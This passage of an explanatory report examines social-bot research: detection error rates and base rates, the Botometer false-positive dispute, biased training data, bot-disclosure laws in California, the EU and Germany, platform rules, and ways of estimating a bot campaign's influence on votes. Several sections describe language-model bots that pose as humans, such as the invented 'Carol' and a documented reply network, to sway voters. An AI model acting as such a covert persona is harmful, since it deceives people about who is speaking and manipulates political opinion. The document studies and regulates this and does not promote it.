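| Humans flagged | 900 of 9,000 | 980 of 9,800 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Bots as a share of flagged accounts | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| Share of all accounts flagged | 18% | 11.6% | 10% |

This is the base-rate problem. When humans greatly outnumber bots, even a low rate of mislabeling humans as bots produces many false alarms. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would put the bot share at 18 percent in the first case and 11.6 percent in the second, although the true share had fallen by four fifths. A debate with no bots would appear to have 10 percent bots.

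In principle, the researcher can correct the total. If *p* is the true share of bots, the detector flags 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the accounts, which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Subtracting 0.1 from the flagged share and dividing by 0.8 gives *p*, so a flagged share of 11.6 percent corresponds to a true share of 2 percent.

But the correction requires very precise error rates. If the detector flags 11 percent of humans rather than 10, the same 11.6 percent means fewer than 1 percent of the accounts are bots. Error rates also differ between groups of users, so a rate measured among American students may be wrong for German pensioners.

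### Two well-known estimates

Varol and colleagues estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots. They examined about 14 million English-language accounts over three months from October 2015, and counted an account as active if it had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 in those months. In 2014, Twitter had estimated that 5 to 8.5 percent of its users were bots.

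The estimated share of bots was 9 percent when the software was trained only on the old honeypot bots, and up to 15 percent when it was trained only on the newer, hand-labelled accounts. Varol and colleagues acknowledged that such estimates depend heavily on how researchers define bots and how sophisticated the bots are. They thought even 15 percent might be too low, because some bots could have fooled the volunteers.

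The estimate could also have been too high. When the researchers weighted their results to match the scores of real accounts, the version trained on honeypot data agreed with the volunteers on 86 percent of accounts. The 14 percent on which they disagreed was roughly as large as the share of bots the researchers were trying to measure. Humans mistaken for bots and bots mistaken for humans partly cancel out in the total, but nobody could know how closely they did so across 14 million accounts.

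For *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) collected 20.7 million election tweets by 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October 2016. They estimated that about 400,000 bots had posted 3.8 million of these tweets, nearly a fifth.

Twitter's download limits prevented the researchers from testing every account, so they ran BotOrNot on the 50,000 most active. It scored 7,183 of these, about 14 percent, above 0.5, and they applied that share to all the accounts. More than 98 percent of the accounts went untested. These had posted about three election tweets each on average, compared with about 250 for the tested accounts, so there was little reason to expect the same share of bots among them.

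The estimate for tweets has a firmer basis, because the 7,183 flagged accounts alone posted 2.3 million tweets, or 11 percent of the total. But it still depends on those accounts being bots. Botometer tended to flag unusually active people, and there are many of them during a presidential election.

### The dispute over false positives

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer mainly on accounts that a person could classify easily. They used members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that were mostly labelled, and accounts from Varol and colleagues' hand-labelled set. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts daily for three months in 2019.

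In a simulated population where 15 percent of accounts were bots, Botometer missed about 80 percent of the bots, and about 41 percent of the accounts it flagged were human. Accounts counted as bots if they scored above 0.76, a strict threshold taken from an earlier study of German political parties' followers.

In a population of 100,000, that means it would flag about 3,000 of the 15,000 bots along with roughly 2,100 people. The total of 5,100 would be far too low, even though two in five of the flagged accounts were human. False positives do not always make a count too high. But a researcher who then analysed what "the bots" had posted would be including posts by many people.

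The results were worse for German accounts. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined the German politicians with the labelled bots, 76 percent of the accounts flagged as bots were human. Scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27 percent of the labelled bots, which were mainly English-language, scored both above and below the threshold, so a count could depend on the day the researchers ran the software.

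Botometer's developers responded that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above the threshold and found that only one had done so, by automatically sending her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still considered Botometer useful as one step in an investigation, provided that researchers also checked accounts by hand.

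In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) called the whole field "fundamentally flawed". They argued that the usual way of counting bots was circular. A lower threshold for classifying an account as a bot gives a higher count, and the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out.

They also tried to replicate Keller and Klinger's study of German parties' followers, which had found that 9.9 percent were bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8 percent of about 522,000 followers at the same threshold, and 67 percent at the more common threshold of 0.5.

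Gallwitz and Kreil then examined 109 of the accounts above the stricter threshold and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet, which was enough for a score close to the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

They found a similar pattern when they checked suspected bots from a study of tweets about vaccines, using a list shared by its lead author, Adam Dunn. Of 121 accounts, 116 showed no sign of automation. Their owners included a trauma surgeon, a paediatric nurse practitioner and a medical student in Rwanda. The other five used some automation but had not tried to spread criticism of vaccines.

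These checks are strong evidence that most of the flagged accounts were human, but they do not justify Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion that the best estimate of the number of bots among the German followers was zero. If 2.7 percent of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300, had been bots, a random sample of 109 would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not check accounts below the threshold, so they could not say how many bots Botometer had missed.

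### Problems with the training data

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) investigated why bot detectors did so well in published tests. In one widely used dataset of about 14,000 accounts, a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake", separated bots from humans with 98 percent accuracy. The human accounts had all used the word because they came from earlier research on natural disasters.

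In another dataset, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave the right answer 82 percent of the time, five percentage points below the best detector. The researchers who built the dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. A complex detector trained on such data may pick up similar patterns, which reflect how researchers collected the accounts but reveal little about how bots behave.

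Hays and colleagues trained bot-detection software on all but one of ten datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Guessing gives 50 percent, and in seven of the ten tests the software scored between 52 and 62 percent. The better results came from datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. A published accuracy of 95 percent may therefore be of little help in correcting a bot count for a new debate.

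### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci and colleagues replied to both papers. They had a stake in the dispute, since co-author Filippo Menczer had helped to develop Botometer and Cresci had led the creation of some of the datasets that Hays and colleagues criticised.

One of the main objections from Cresci and colleagues was that Gallwitz and Kreil had shifted between definitions. Many detectors look for any account that is at least partly automated. Gallwitz and Kreil quoted a narrower definition, under which a social bot poses as a human, and then listed @Reuters, the news agency's account, among the mistakes of the detector Botometer. Cresci and colleagues argued that an account that posts headlines automatically is a bot, so labelling it human makes a correct result look like a false positive.

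Cresci and colleagues are right about automated news accounts if any automated account counts as a bot, but this objection applies to only a small part of the evidence. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts among the 109 German followers that had posted through games or other platforms, and five partly automated accounts among the 121 in the vaccine sample. If their descriptions are accurate, most of the remaining accounts were false positives under either definition. Cresci and colleagues also reasonably object that Gallwitz and Kreil did not publish the criteria they used to judge accounts.

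Another objection was that the tests were unrepresentative. Gallwitz and Kreil had reported that Botometer flagged 47 percent of members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018. Staff often manage such accounts with special software, so this error rate may not apply to ordinary users. The rate also fell to 0.4 percent a year later, perhaps because the developers had added the accounts to the training data. But Gallwitz and Kreil themselves warned that hand-picked lists could not show how Botometer performed in practice, so they checked flagged accounts from actual studies.

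Cresci and colleagues also noted that the attempted replication of Keller and Klinger's study used different followers and a different version of the detector. This is a fair defence of the original study, but it also suggests that a software update can greatly change the bot count. Their complaint that Gallwitz and Kreil examined only 0.04 percent of the flagged accounts is weaker, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many accounts it contains, and 109 were enough to show that Botometer had a serious problem.

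Cresci and colleagues argued that it was unfair of Hays and colleagues to compare a simple rule fitted to one dataset with a general detector, particularly if the rule used information that had helped to label the accounts. But Hays and colleagues used these rules to expose weaknesses in the data and did not propose them as working detectors. Cresci and colleagues' stronger point was that the paper had tested only software that learns from labelled accounts, not methods that look for groups of accounts.

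Some researchers have doubted that anyone could assemble a fully representative dataset of bots. Bots in the same botnet share unusual features because they have the same operator, and researchers cannot randomly sample botnets they have not found. This helps explain why the datasets are biased, and it makes a detector's error rate across all bots hard to measure.

The two sides agree more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Cresci and colleagues describe bot detection as "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and advise researchers to try several thresholds and check some results by hand. They defend the field mainly by pointing to particular campaigns that researchers uncovered and platforms then removed, rather than by defending an estimate of the percentage of bots across Twitter.

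The network of language-model accounts that Linvill and Warren documented in 2024 is a clear counterexample to Gallwitz and Kreil's claim that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. The claim was doubtful even in 2022, given the flooding of Russian election hashtags in 2011.

### Less data and more fluent bots

Most of this research used Twitter because it supplied data freely. Cresci and colleagues describe how platforms have since restricted access. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, shortly before it became X. Reddit restricted its own free data, and Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool for studying Facebook and Instagram. Researchers therefore find it harder to collect new examples of bots, update their detectors or check one another's counts. The restrictions affect bot operators much less, because a bot can post through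 an ordinary browser.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data in response to reasonable requests. TikTok, Meta and Google had started access programmes by 2024, but Cresci and colleagues found them much more limited than the earlier arrangements, with strict and opaque application procedures. Mastodon and Bluesky are more open, but they have fewer users, and researchers lack reliable examples of bots there for training detection software.

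Language models have made some older signals less useful. A conversational bot can write varied posts, answer people and have a detailed profile, so its measured features may fall well within the human range. But software can often still recognise AI writing from the text alone, as Pagan and colleagues' classifier did in 2025 and the commercial detector GPTZero did in 2026.

But AI wrote half of the texts in both tests, a share that is unlikely in most real discussions. Where bots write only a small share of the replies, a classifier's false alarms could easily outnumber the bot replies it catches. Text also does not show who runs an account. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a comment and then posts it by hand could trigger the same detector as Carol.

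Evidence about groups may therefore become more important. Shared links, for example, revealed the members of the fox8 botnet even though their text varied. But this evidence gives a count for only one network. Linvill and Warren's total of 686 accounts is a minimum for the network they found, and it doesn't measure the share of all political accounts on X that were bots.

### The Georgia figure of one in four replies

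The company Cyabra reported that up to one in four replies on X in the 2026 race for governor in the US state of Georgia came from inauthentic accounts. Counts like this are hard to judge from outside, because a reader would need to know what "inauthentic" meant, how the company identified the accounts, which replies it counted and how often it was wrong.

Inauthentic accounts are not necessarily bots, but Cyabra does not always distinguish between them. Its *Analyzing Fake Profiles’ Impact on Romania’s Election Crisis* gives a figure for fake accounts, then refers to "bot activity" in the same discussion. The Georgia figure therefore should not be read as the share of replies written by software.

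Press coverage only partly explains Cyabra's method. David Low, the company's marketing chief, told WSB-TV that the accounts find heated conversations between real people and amplify them. Nearly simultaneous replies were one sign of coordination, but thousands of genuine viewers may also reply to the same posts within seconds during a televised debate. It therefore matters whether Cyabra had other evidence against each account, and whether all the accounts behind the one-in-four figure belonged to the coordinated group.

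Counting different things can also give very different results. In Romania, Cyabra classed 16 percent of the accounts in a discussion as fake, but attributed 34 percent of the engagement on one politician's post to fake profiles. The Georgia figure is for replies, so a few very active accounts could have produced much of it. It is also a maximum, not an average for the campaign.

This makes comparisons with earlier elections risky. Cyabra's *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6 to 9 percent in tweets about Georgia's 2022 Senate race. Inauthentic activity may have increased since then, but the 2022 figure covered tweets about the race generally, while the 2026 figure was the highest share found in replies. Changes are easier to measure when researchers use the same method throughout, because constant errors affect both the earlier and later figures. For example, *Yandex Strikes,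 Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the research company Graphika, found no notable decline in Russian bot activity after the drone strikes on Yandex's data centres, a finding that does not require a total for all Russian bots.

The share of inauthentic replies implied by Cyabra's result depends heavily on its error rate. If its method identifies 90 percent of replies from inauthentic accounts but also wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine replies, a result of 25 percent means that about 19 percent really came from inauthentic accounts. If it wrongly flags 20 percent of genuine replies, the true share is about 7 percent. If Cyabra published the account names and its criteria, other researchers could check a sample, including some accounts it had classed as genuine.

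Even Cyabra's summaries of its own midterm work differ. *How Fake Results Outran the Count on Election Day* mentions coordinated inauthentic accounts in five of six competitive races, while *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* mentions them in all six. The summaries may describe different stages of the research or use slightly different criteria.

Candidates also use these counts against one another. In California's 2026 race for governor, Tom Steyer's campaign publicised a Cyabra analysis under the headline *New report uncovers coordinated smear campaign involving more than 3,100 fake accounts*. It said the accounts had promoted a rival, Xavier Becerra, and attacked Steyer, and it raised the possibility that Becerra's campaign was responsible. Its evidence included synchronised posting and copied messages, which real supporters can also produce when they share a prepared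 text.

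## Which kinds of bot must disclose that they are automated?

California, the European Union and Germany all have laws that call for some bots to disclose that they are automated, but each law uses a different test. California's depends on what the operator intends, the EU's on whether an AI system talks to people or writes for the public, and Germany's on whether the account looks like a person's. An undisclosed conversational bot could break all three laws, while a bot that only adds likes may break none.

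### California: intent to deceive

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since 1 July 2019, prohibits certain deceptive uses of bots but does not impose a general duty to label them. To violate it, an operator must intend to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. The operator must also aim to influence a vote in an election or encourage a purchase or sale. An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

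The law's requirement about content is easy to overlook. Suppose the Millbrook bus lane is on the ballot, and Carol, the invented resident, argues against it using accurate timetables. Voters are wrong about who is writing, but the operator could argue that the content deceived nobody. Carol's story about her disabled mother would be harder to defend, because that content is false. The law may also miss a bot that spends a year stirring up anger about immigration without mentioning a vote.

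The law defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie. An account on which a person writes half the posts would therefore fall outside the law, even if the other half were deceptive. A bill to amend the law passed the state Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

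### The European Union: AI that converses or informs the public

Two duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act matter for social bots, and both have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, but not these, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The amendment gave developers of existing systems until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark AI output in a way that software can read.

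The first duty applies to providers, the people or companies that develop an AI system or have it developed. A system meant to interact directly with people must tell them that it is an AI, no later than the start of the interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. Such a system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for someone, must also name the person they are acting for. Carol's program might then have to state that it was an AI working for a group of Millbrook shopkeepers. Disclosing who it worked for could matter more than the AI label, since people were much harder to persuade once they knew a chatbot's goal.

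The disclosure duty in Article 50 does not cover simple rule-based replies, because they do not involve an AI system. It therefore requires no label on a scripted bot that posts false claims about postal voting, though it does require one on a language model that answers voters' questions accurately. The duty also does not cover AI-written replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

The second duty requires deployers, those who use an AI system under their own authority, to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets this broadly, to include opinions and local issues, such as an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. If an aggregator account used a language model to summarise the *Millbrook Herald*'s council reports, its operator would normally have to label the summaries,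 but an account that copied the headlines would need no label.

Deployers can omit the label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, including its accuracy, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A quick grammar check is not enough. The identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be public.

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the second duty. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, the draft guidelines would have required a label on private posts that "can influence political opinion". The section on personal use in the final guidelines has no such condition, and its examples of exempt use include deepfakes that private individuals share on social media. A hobbyist can therefore post AI-written political comments without a label, but a party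 probably cannot have a volunteer do so on its behalf.

AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The guidelines give the example of a study on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit might qualify if researchers ran it in the EU, although it would still break the forum's rules.

The definition of a provider may leave a gap, because it refers to someone who puts a system into service under their own name or trademark, which a covert operator avoids doing. A court might well reject that as a defence. Article 50 also does not apply to a language model on its own, so the developer of a model such as Dolphin, which was used to run the reply network that Linvill and Warren found, need not make it identify itself.

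### Germany: accounts that look human

Germany's 16 states signed the Interstate Media Treaty (Medienstaatsvertrag) in 2020. Its § 18, *Informationspflichten und Auskunftsrechte*, requires disclosure when a program automatically creates content or messages on a social network through an account that appears to be meant for use by a person. Each post must have a readable notice beside or before it stating that a program controlling the account created and sent it.

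The treaty's disclosure rule applies regardless of the operator's intent or the subject matter. It also covers prewritten material that software sends automatically, so the program does not have to use AI. The scripted reply bot that falls outside Article 50 would therefore need a label in Germany if its profile looked human.

The German states chose not to ban social bots, because bots have both good and bad uses. The official reasons printed with Bremen's *Gesetz zum Staatsvertrag zur Modernisierung der Medienordnung in Deutschland* (2020) justify labelling on the ground that bots can influence how people form opinions. The main duty falls on whoever uses the bot, but under the Medienstaatsvertrag's *§ 93 Transparenz*, social networks must also ensure that bot posts are labelled. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a platform that merely carries other people's AI content has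 no duty to label it, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing labels.

### Four accounts under the three laws

Suppose four accounts are active before a vote on the bus lane, and that each law applies to the place where it is held:

- The headline feed is called Millbrook News and copies headlines and links from the *Herald*.
- The purchased amplifier has an invented person's name and likes and reposts criticism of the bus lane.
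- The hybrid account belongs to a campaign but also has an invented name. A language model drafts its posts, a campaign worker approves each one, and software publishes them.
- The conversational bot is Carol, whose program replies to voters without human review.

The table shows whether each account would have to disclose its automation or use of AI.

| Account | California | EU, Article 50 | Germany |
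|---|---|---|---|
| Headline feed | No, unless the operator intends to deceive voters | No | Probably not, because it does not look like a person's account |
| Purchased amplifier | Unclear | No, if it follows simple rules and writes nothing | Unclear |
| Hybrid account | Probably not, because a person approves every post | Yes for posts that inform the public, unless the review is thorough and someone takes public responsibility | Unclear |
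| Conversational bot | Yes, if the operator means to deceive voters about the content as well as the account | Yes | Yes, on every post |

Amplifier bots are a difficult case because the laws mainly concern communication. In California, a prosecutor would have to show that a like communicates something and that its content is deceptive. A thousand fake likes give a false impression of support, but each one only marks a post that may be accurate. In Germany, a repost might count as sending prewritten content, but a like is hardly content or a message, and there is nowhere beside it to put a notice.

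Whether German law requires the hybrid account to disclose depends on what "automatically" means, because a program wrote and sent the post, but only after a person had agreed. If the campaign worker copied the draft and posted it by hand, readers would see the same text, but the duty would probably not apply, since no program would be controlling the account.

These gaps matter if disclosure is meant to correct a false impression of public opinion, because the laws apply least clearly to cheap amplifier bots, which are the easiest way to create that impression.

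### What the platforms require

Platforms can go further than these laws, because they can remove an account without proving intent to a court. X requires automated accounts to display a label, according to its *About automated account labels*. It lets bots answer people who mention them, but prohibits automatic replies to anyone who uses a keyword. This would rule out @AI_AGW, the bot that argued with climate change deniers, even with a label. X also prohibits identical posts across several accounts.

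Operators need X's approval before running a bot that posts AI-written replies, and even an approved bot may not impersonate a human. Carol's operator could not get approval without giving up the invented biography. X's *About rules and best practices with account behaviors* also restricts amplifiers by barring automated following intended to attract attention. X's *Automation rules* forbid operators to automate the website instead of using the API, and those who do risk permanent suspension.

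On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced clearer labels for automated accounts in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an "[App]" label. Reddit already labelled content from apps built on its developer platform, and the label began to appear on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers can also register other automated accounts that follow the rules. Reddit may ask some accounts to confirm that a human is in control.

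Meta has long emphasized false identity more than automation. Facebook prohibits fake accounts and networks that coordinate to mislead people, whether software or people run them. A sockpuppet therefore breaks Facebook's rules as much as Carol does, though Reddit's label and X's automation rules are not designed to catch sockpuppets.

Platforms do not always enforce strict rules. X has the most detailed rules on bots of the three platforms, but when NATO's researchers reported fake accounts to it, it left nearly all of them online.

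### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public record of a German case over an unlabelled bot. The closest case under the same treaty concerned advertising. *Influencerin muss Bußgeld in Höhe von 9.500 Euro zahlen* (2022), a statement by LFK, the media regulator in Baden-Württemberg, reports that a Stuttgart court fined a lifestyle influencer €9,500 for failing to label advertisements on Instagram. The influencer, who had more than 400,000 followers, was easy to identify, unlike most operators of covert bots.

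California's law does not seem to have produced a prominent case against a political bot either, though it has been in force for more than seven years. In the EU, there has been little time for cases. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office can act on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. They can fine violators up to €15 million or, for a company, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

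### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Covert foreign operators are unlikely to label their bots. The EU's rules apply to operators abroad who direct AI output at people in the EU, but a regulator has little chance of collecting a fine from a foreign intelligence service. American authorities disrupted the Meliorator bot farm by seizing its domains, which did not require a labelling law.

Disclosure duties are more likely to work on campaigns, public relations agencies and software companies that have a public name and assets within legal reach. These operators may matter a good deal, since Linvill and Warren thought a domestic campaign could have run the network they found. But if only some operators comply, people who get used to seeing labels on bots may be more inclined to assume that an unlabelled account is human.

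Disclosure could also expose anonymous speakers. An "automated" label does not reveal who runs an account, so the risk depends on what else the rules require. *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that Reddit says it does not want users' real-world identities when it checks that they are human. The EU, by contrast, requires an AI agent to name the person it acts for, and an activist group that drafts political posts with AI must either label them or make public who is responsible. Groups that need anonymity can choose the label, but some readers may then dismiss what they write.

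A notice on every post can spoil satire that depends on a character. The AI Act has lighter disclosure rules for satirical deepfakes, but these don't cover conversations with a bot. California's law is the most lenient toward satirists, since a parody bot needs no label if it isn't meant to deceive voters or customers. Because intent is hard to prove, the same test also protects some dishonest operators.

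Unreliable detection is a serious objection to making platforms label every bot. Detectors produce false alarms, so a platform that feared fines might label many real users as automated. *Whitepaper Medienstaatsvertrag*, a guide by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, interprets the treaty as requiring labels when an account is recognisable as a social bot. This would spare platforms the impossible task of identifying every bot, but would leave the best-disguised ones unlabelled.

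Detecting bots is less of an obstacle when the duty to disclose falls on operators. An authority then needs evidence about one operation, such as leaked instructions, payment records or an AI company's logs, and does not have to classify millions of accounts. It can also examine software that companies sell for running personas, because the EU's first duty applies to how a provider designs the system.

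## How should a bot operation's political influence be judged?

A bot's post can change a vote only if a voter sees it, takes it in, thinks or acts differently because of it, and has not changed back by polling day. Counts of posts and accounts reveal nothing about any of these steps. An analyst who wants to judge an operation's influence has to estimate six quantities:

1. Activity is the number of posts, likes or replies the bots produce.
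2. Exposure is the number of people who see them. Other bots do not count, and someone who sees ten posts is still one person.
3. Attention is the share of those people who take in the message instead of scrolling past it.
4. Change is the share of attentive people who alter their vote, or their decision to vote.
5. Persistence is the share of those changes that last until the election.
6. Eligibility is the share of the people still affected who can and do vote in that election.

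If *N* people see the posts, and *a*, *c*, *p* and *e* are the shares for attention, change, persistence and eligibility, the number of votes changed is *N* × *a* × *c* × *p* × *e*. The analyst can compare this number with the likely margin of victory. Activity is not a separate term because it affects the result only through *N*. Since the shares are multiplied, a single share close to zero makes the total tiny even if the others are large.

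The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* applies his distinction to AI and notes that most research has measured only acceptance, since participants in an experiment receive the message by design.

The weak link differs from one kind of bot to another:

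| Kind of bot | Strong link | Weak link | Evidence that would measure the weak link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator account | Activity, because it can post all day for almost nothing | Exposure, unless a reporter or popular account passes its posts on | Views by real people, and a record of who cites the posts |
| Amplifier bot | Activity, and exposure if fake likes affect the platform's ranking | Change, because a like contains no argument | A comparison of similar posts that receive fake likes at random |
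| Scripted replier | Exposure, because people are already reading the thread | Change, because it ignores what people answer | Opinions of people who see the same thread with and without its replies |
| Hybrid account | Change, if a person takes over when someone answers | Activity, because staff have limited time | The operator's records of conversations |
| Conversational bot | Change, among people who keep talking | Exposure and attention | The number of real people who reply more than once |

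Persistence is a problem for all of them, since even the effect of a full conversation mostly wears off within months.

### A million posts and ten thousand conversations

Suppose two groups want to defeat a transport plan in a regional referendum. One runs amplifier bots that make a million posts, and the other runs conversational bots that hold ten thousand conversations. All the numbers in this table are invented:

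| | Amplifier bots | Conversational bots | Amplifier bots, if the platform promotes their posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1,000,000 posts | 10,000 conversations | 1,000,000 posts |
| People exposed | 200,000 | 10,000 | 800,000 |
| People who pay attention | 20,000 (10%) | 5,000 (50%) | 80,000 (10%) |
| People who change their vote | 100 (0.5%) | 200 (4%) | 400 (0.5%) |
| Changes that last until the vote | 40 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
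| Votes changed | 20 (50%) | 40 (50%) | 80 (50%) |

The amplifier bots would look a hundred times as important if judged by their number of posts, but they change half as many votes in the first two columns. The last column changes only the assumed number of people exposed, and there the amplifier bots change more votes. Research on whether fake engagement attracts real readers is too mixed to show which column is more realistic.

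Other assumptions matter just as much. If the conversational bots argued with anyone who mentioned the plan, and only 5 percent of those people could vote in the region, the bots would change four votes instead of 40. None of these totals would change the result of a referendum decided by 5,000 votes, but some could if the margin were 30.

Estimates of a political bot's influence are sensitive to whether they include people who never talk to it. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a political chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate below 1 percent. In the same project's first survey experiment, where participants had already agreed to take part, a chatbot raised support for giving undocumented immigrants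 cheaper in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks.

The researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. For the advertisements, they asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, and did not reduce the chatbots' effect at all. With the median answer, the advertisements would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbots.

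### The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016

The best evidence on a real operation comes from a study of the Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans on social media. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names with a polling company. The company surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to the agency.

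Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million American users had at least one post from the Russian campaign in their timelines in the eight months before the election. But 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month, the median respondent had no Russian posts in their timeline, and the average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

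Reach was just as uneven among the agency's accounts, with 1 percent of them supplying 89 percent of the Russian posts in respondents' timelines. The number of accounts was therefore a very poor guide to the campaign's reach. Most exposure came through retweets by ordinary users rather than from following the agency's accounts.

People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. The simple formula uses averages, so it misses this kind of difference. Suppose 900 committed supporters of a candidate and 100 undecided voters see a post. If it wins over 1 percent of the undecided voters and none of the others, the candidate gains one vote. An analyst who assumed that half of the audience was undecided would predict five.

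Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. In their best estimate, exposure was associated with a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 percent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

The upper end of that interval, 0.78 points, applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21 percent of American adults. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if Wisconsin was typical, a shift of that size among its Twitter users would have changed the margin among all its voters by about a third of a point. Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states Hillary Clinton would have needed, by 0.77 points.

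Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, had already looked for effects a year after the election. In October and November 2017, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They compared people who first had contact with the agency's accounts between the surveys with people who did not. Contact included liking or retweeting a post, following an account, or having a friend who mentioned one.

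Six measures, covering feelings about the other party, political opinions and the political accounts people followed, showed no significant change. Among people who had any contact with the operation, that contact made up an average of 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets. The people most likely to have contact already followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side.

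### What these null results can exclude

Both studies make it unlikely that the campaign greatly changed the views of the average Twitter user who encountered it, but they are weaker evidence against small effects. The main comparison by Bail and colleagues included only 44 people who had contact with the accounts. A simple comparison of this group with the 1,106 people in the control group would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Bail and colleagues also found no effect in a larger analysis that included 213 people who had contact with the accounts, but it measured only whether people placed themselves on the left or right.

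Eady and colleagues had a larger sample and could rule out relationships above 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures of opinion. Smaller effects could still matter in politics. If the standard deviation on a 100-point scale was 30 points, 0.2 standard deviations would be six points, about the effect of a single persuasive message in a paid experiment. Most of the exposures also came from 1 percent of the 1,496 people, or about 15, which is too few to show reliably what heavy exposure does.

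People were not randomly assigned to see the Russian posts, so those who saw them may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not fully account for. Eady and colleagues also knew only which posts were in someone's timeline, not which ones the person read. Neither study covers Facebook, where the agency's pages brought opposing crowds to a street in Houston, or the hacking that was also part of Russia's interference.

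People largely ran these accounts by hand, so the results do not directly measure the effect of bots. They apply best to the exposure link, because bots compete for the same readers and can also reach mainly people who already agree with them. They are much weaker evidence of how a conversational bot would affect someone who answered it.

### Apparent majorities that silence people

Bots may also affect politics without changing anyone's mind. According to the spiral of silence theory, which the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed, people speak up less when their opinion seems unpopular because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look even less popular, so others stop expressing it too. Eventually a minority view can look like a consensus even though most people privately disagree with it.

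Suppose 50 people in Millbrook openly support the new bus lane and 50 openly oppose it. Four bots join the opponents, which reduces supporters to 48 percent of the voices. Five supporters who dislike being in a minority stop posting, and the supporters' share falls to 45 percent. That drop discourages ten more from posting, and the share falls to 39 percent. The town is still evenly divided, but someone reading the discussion would think the opponents were well ahead.

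Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process in a network where, as on social media, a few accounts have many more connections than the rest. Each simulated person held one of two opinions and expressed it only when confident enough. Their confidence depended on the opinions their neighbours in the network expressed. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2 to 4 percent of the network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases.

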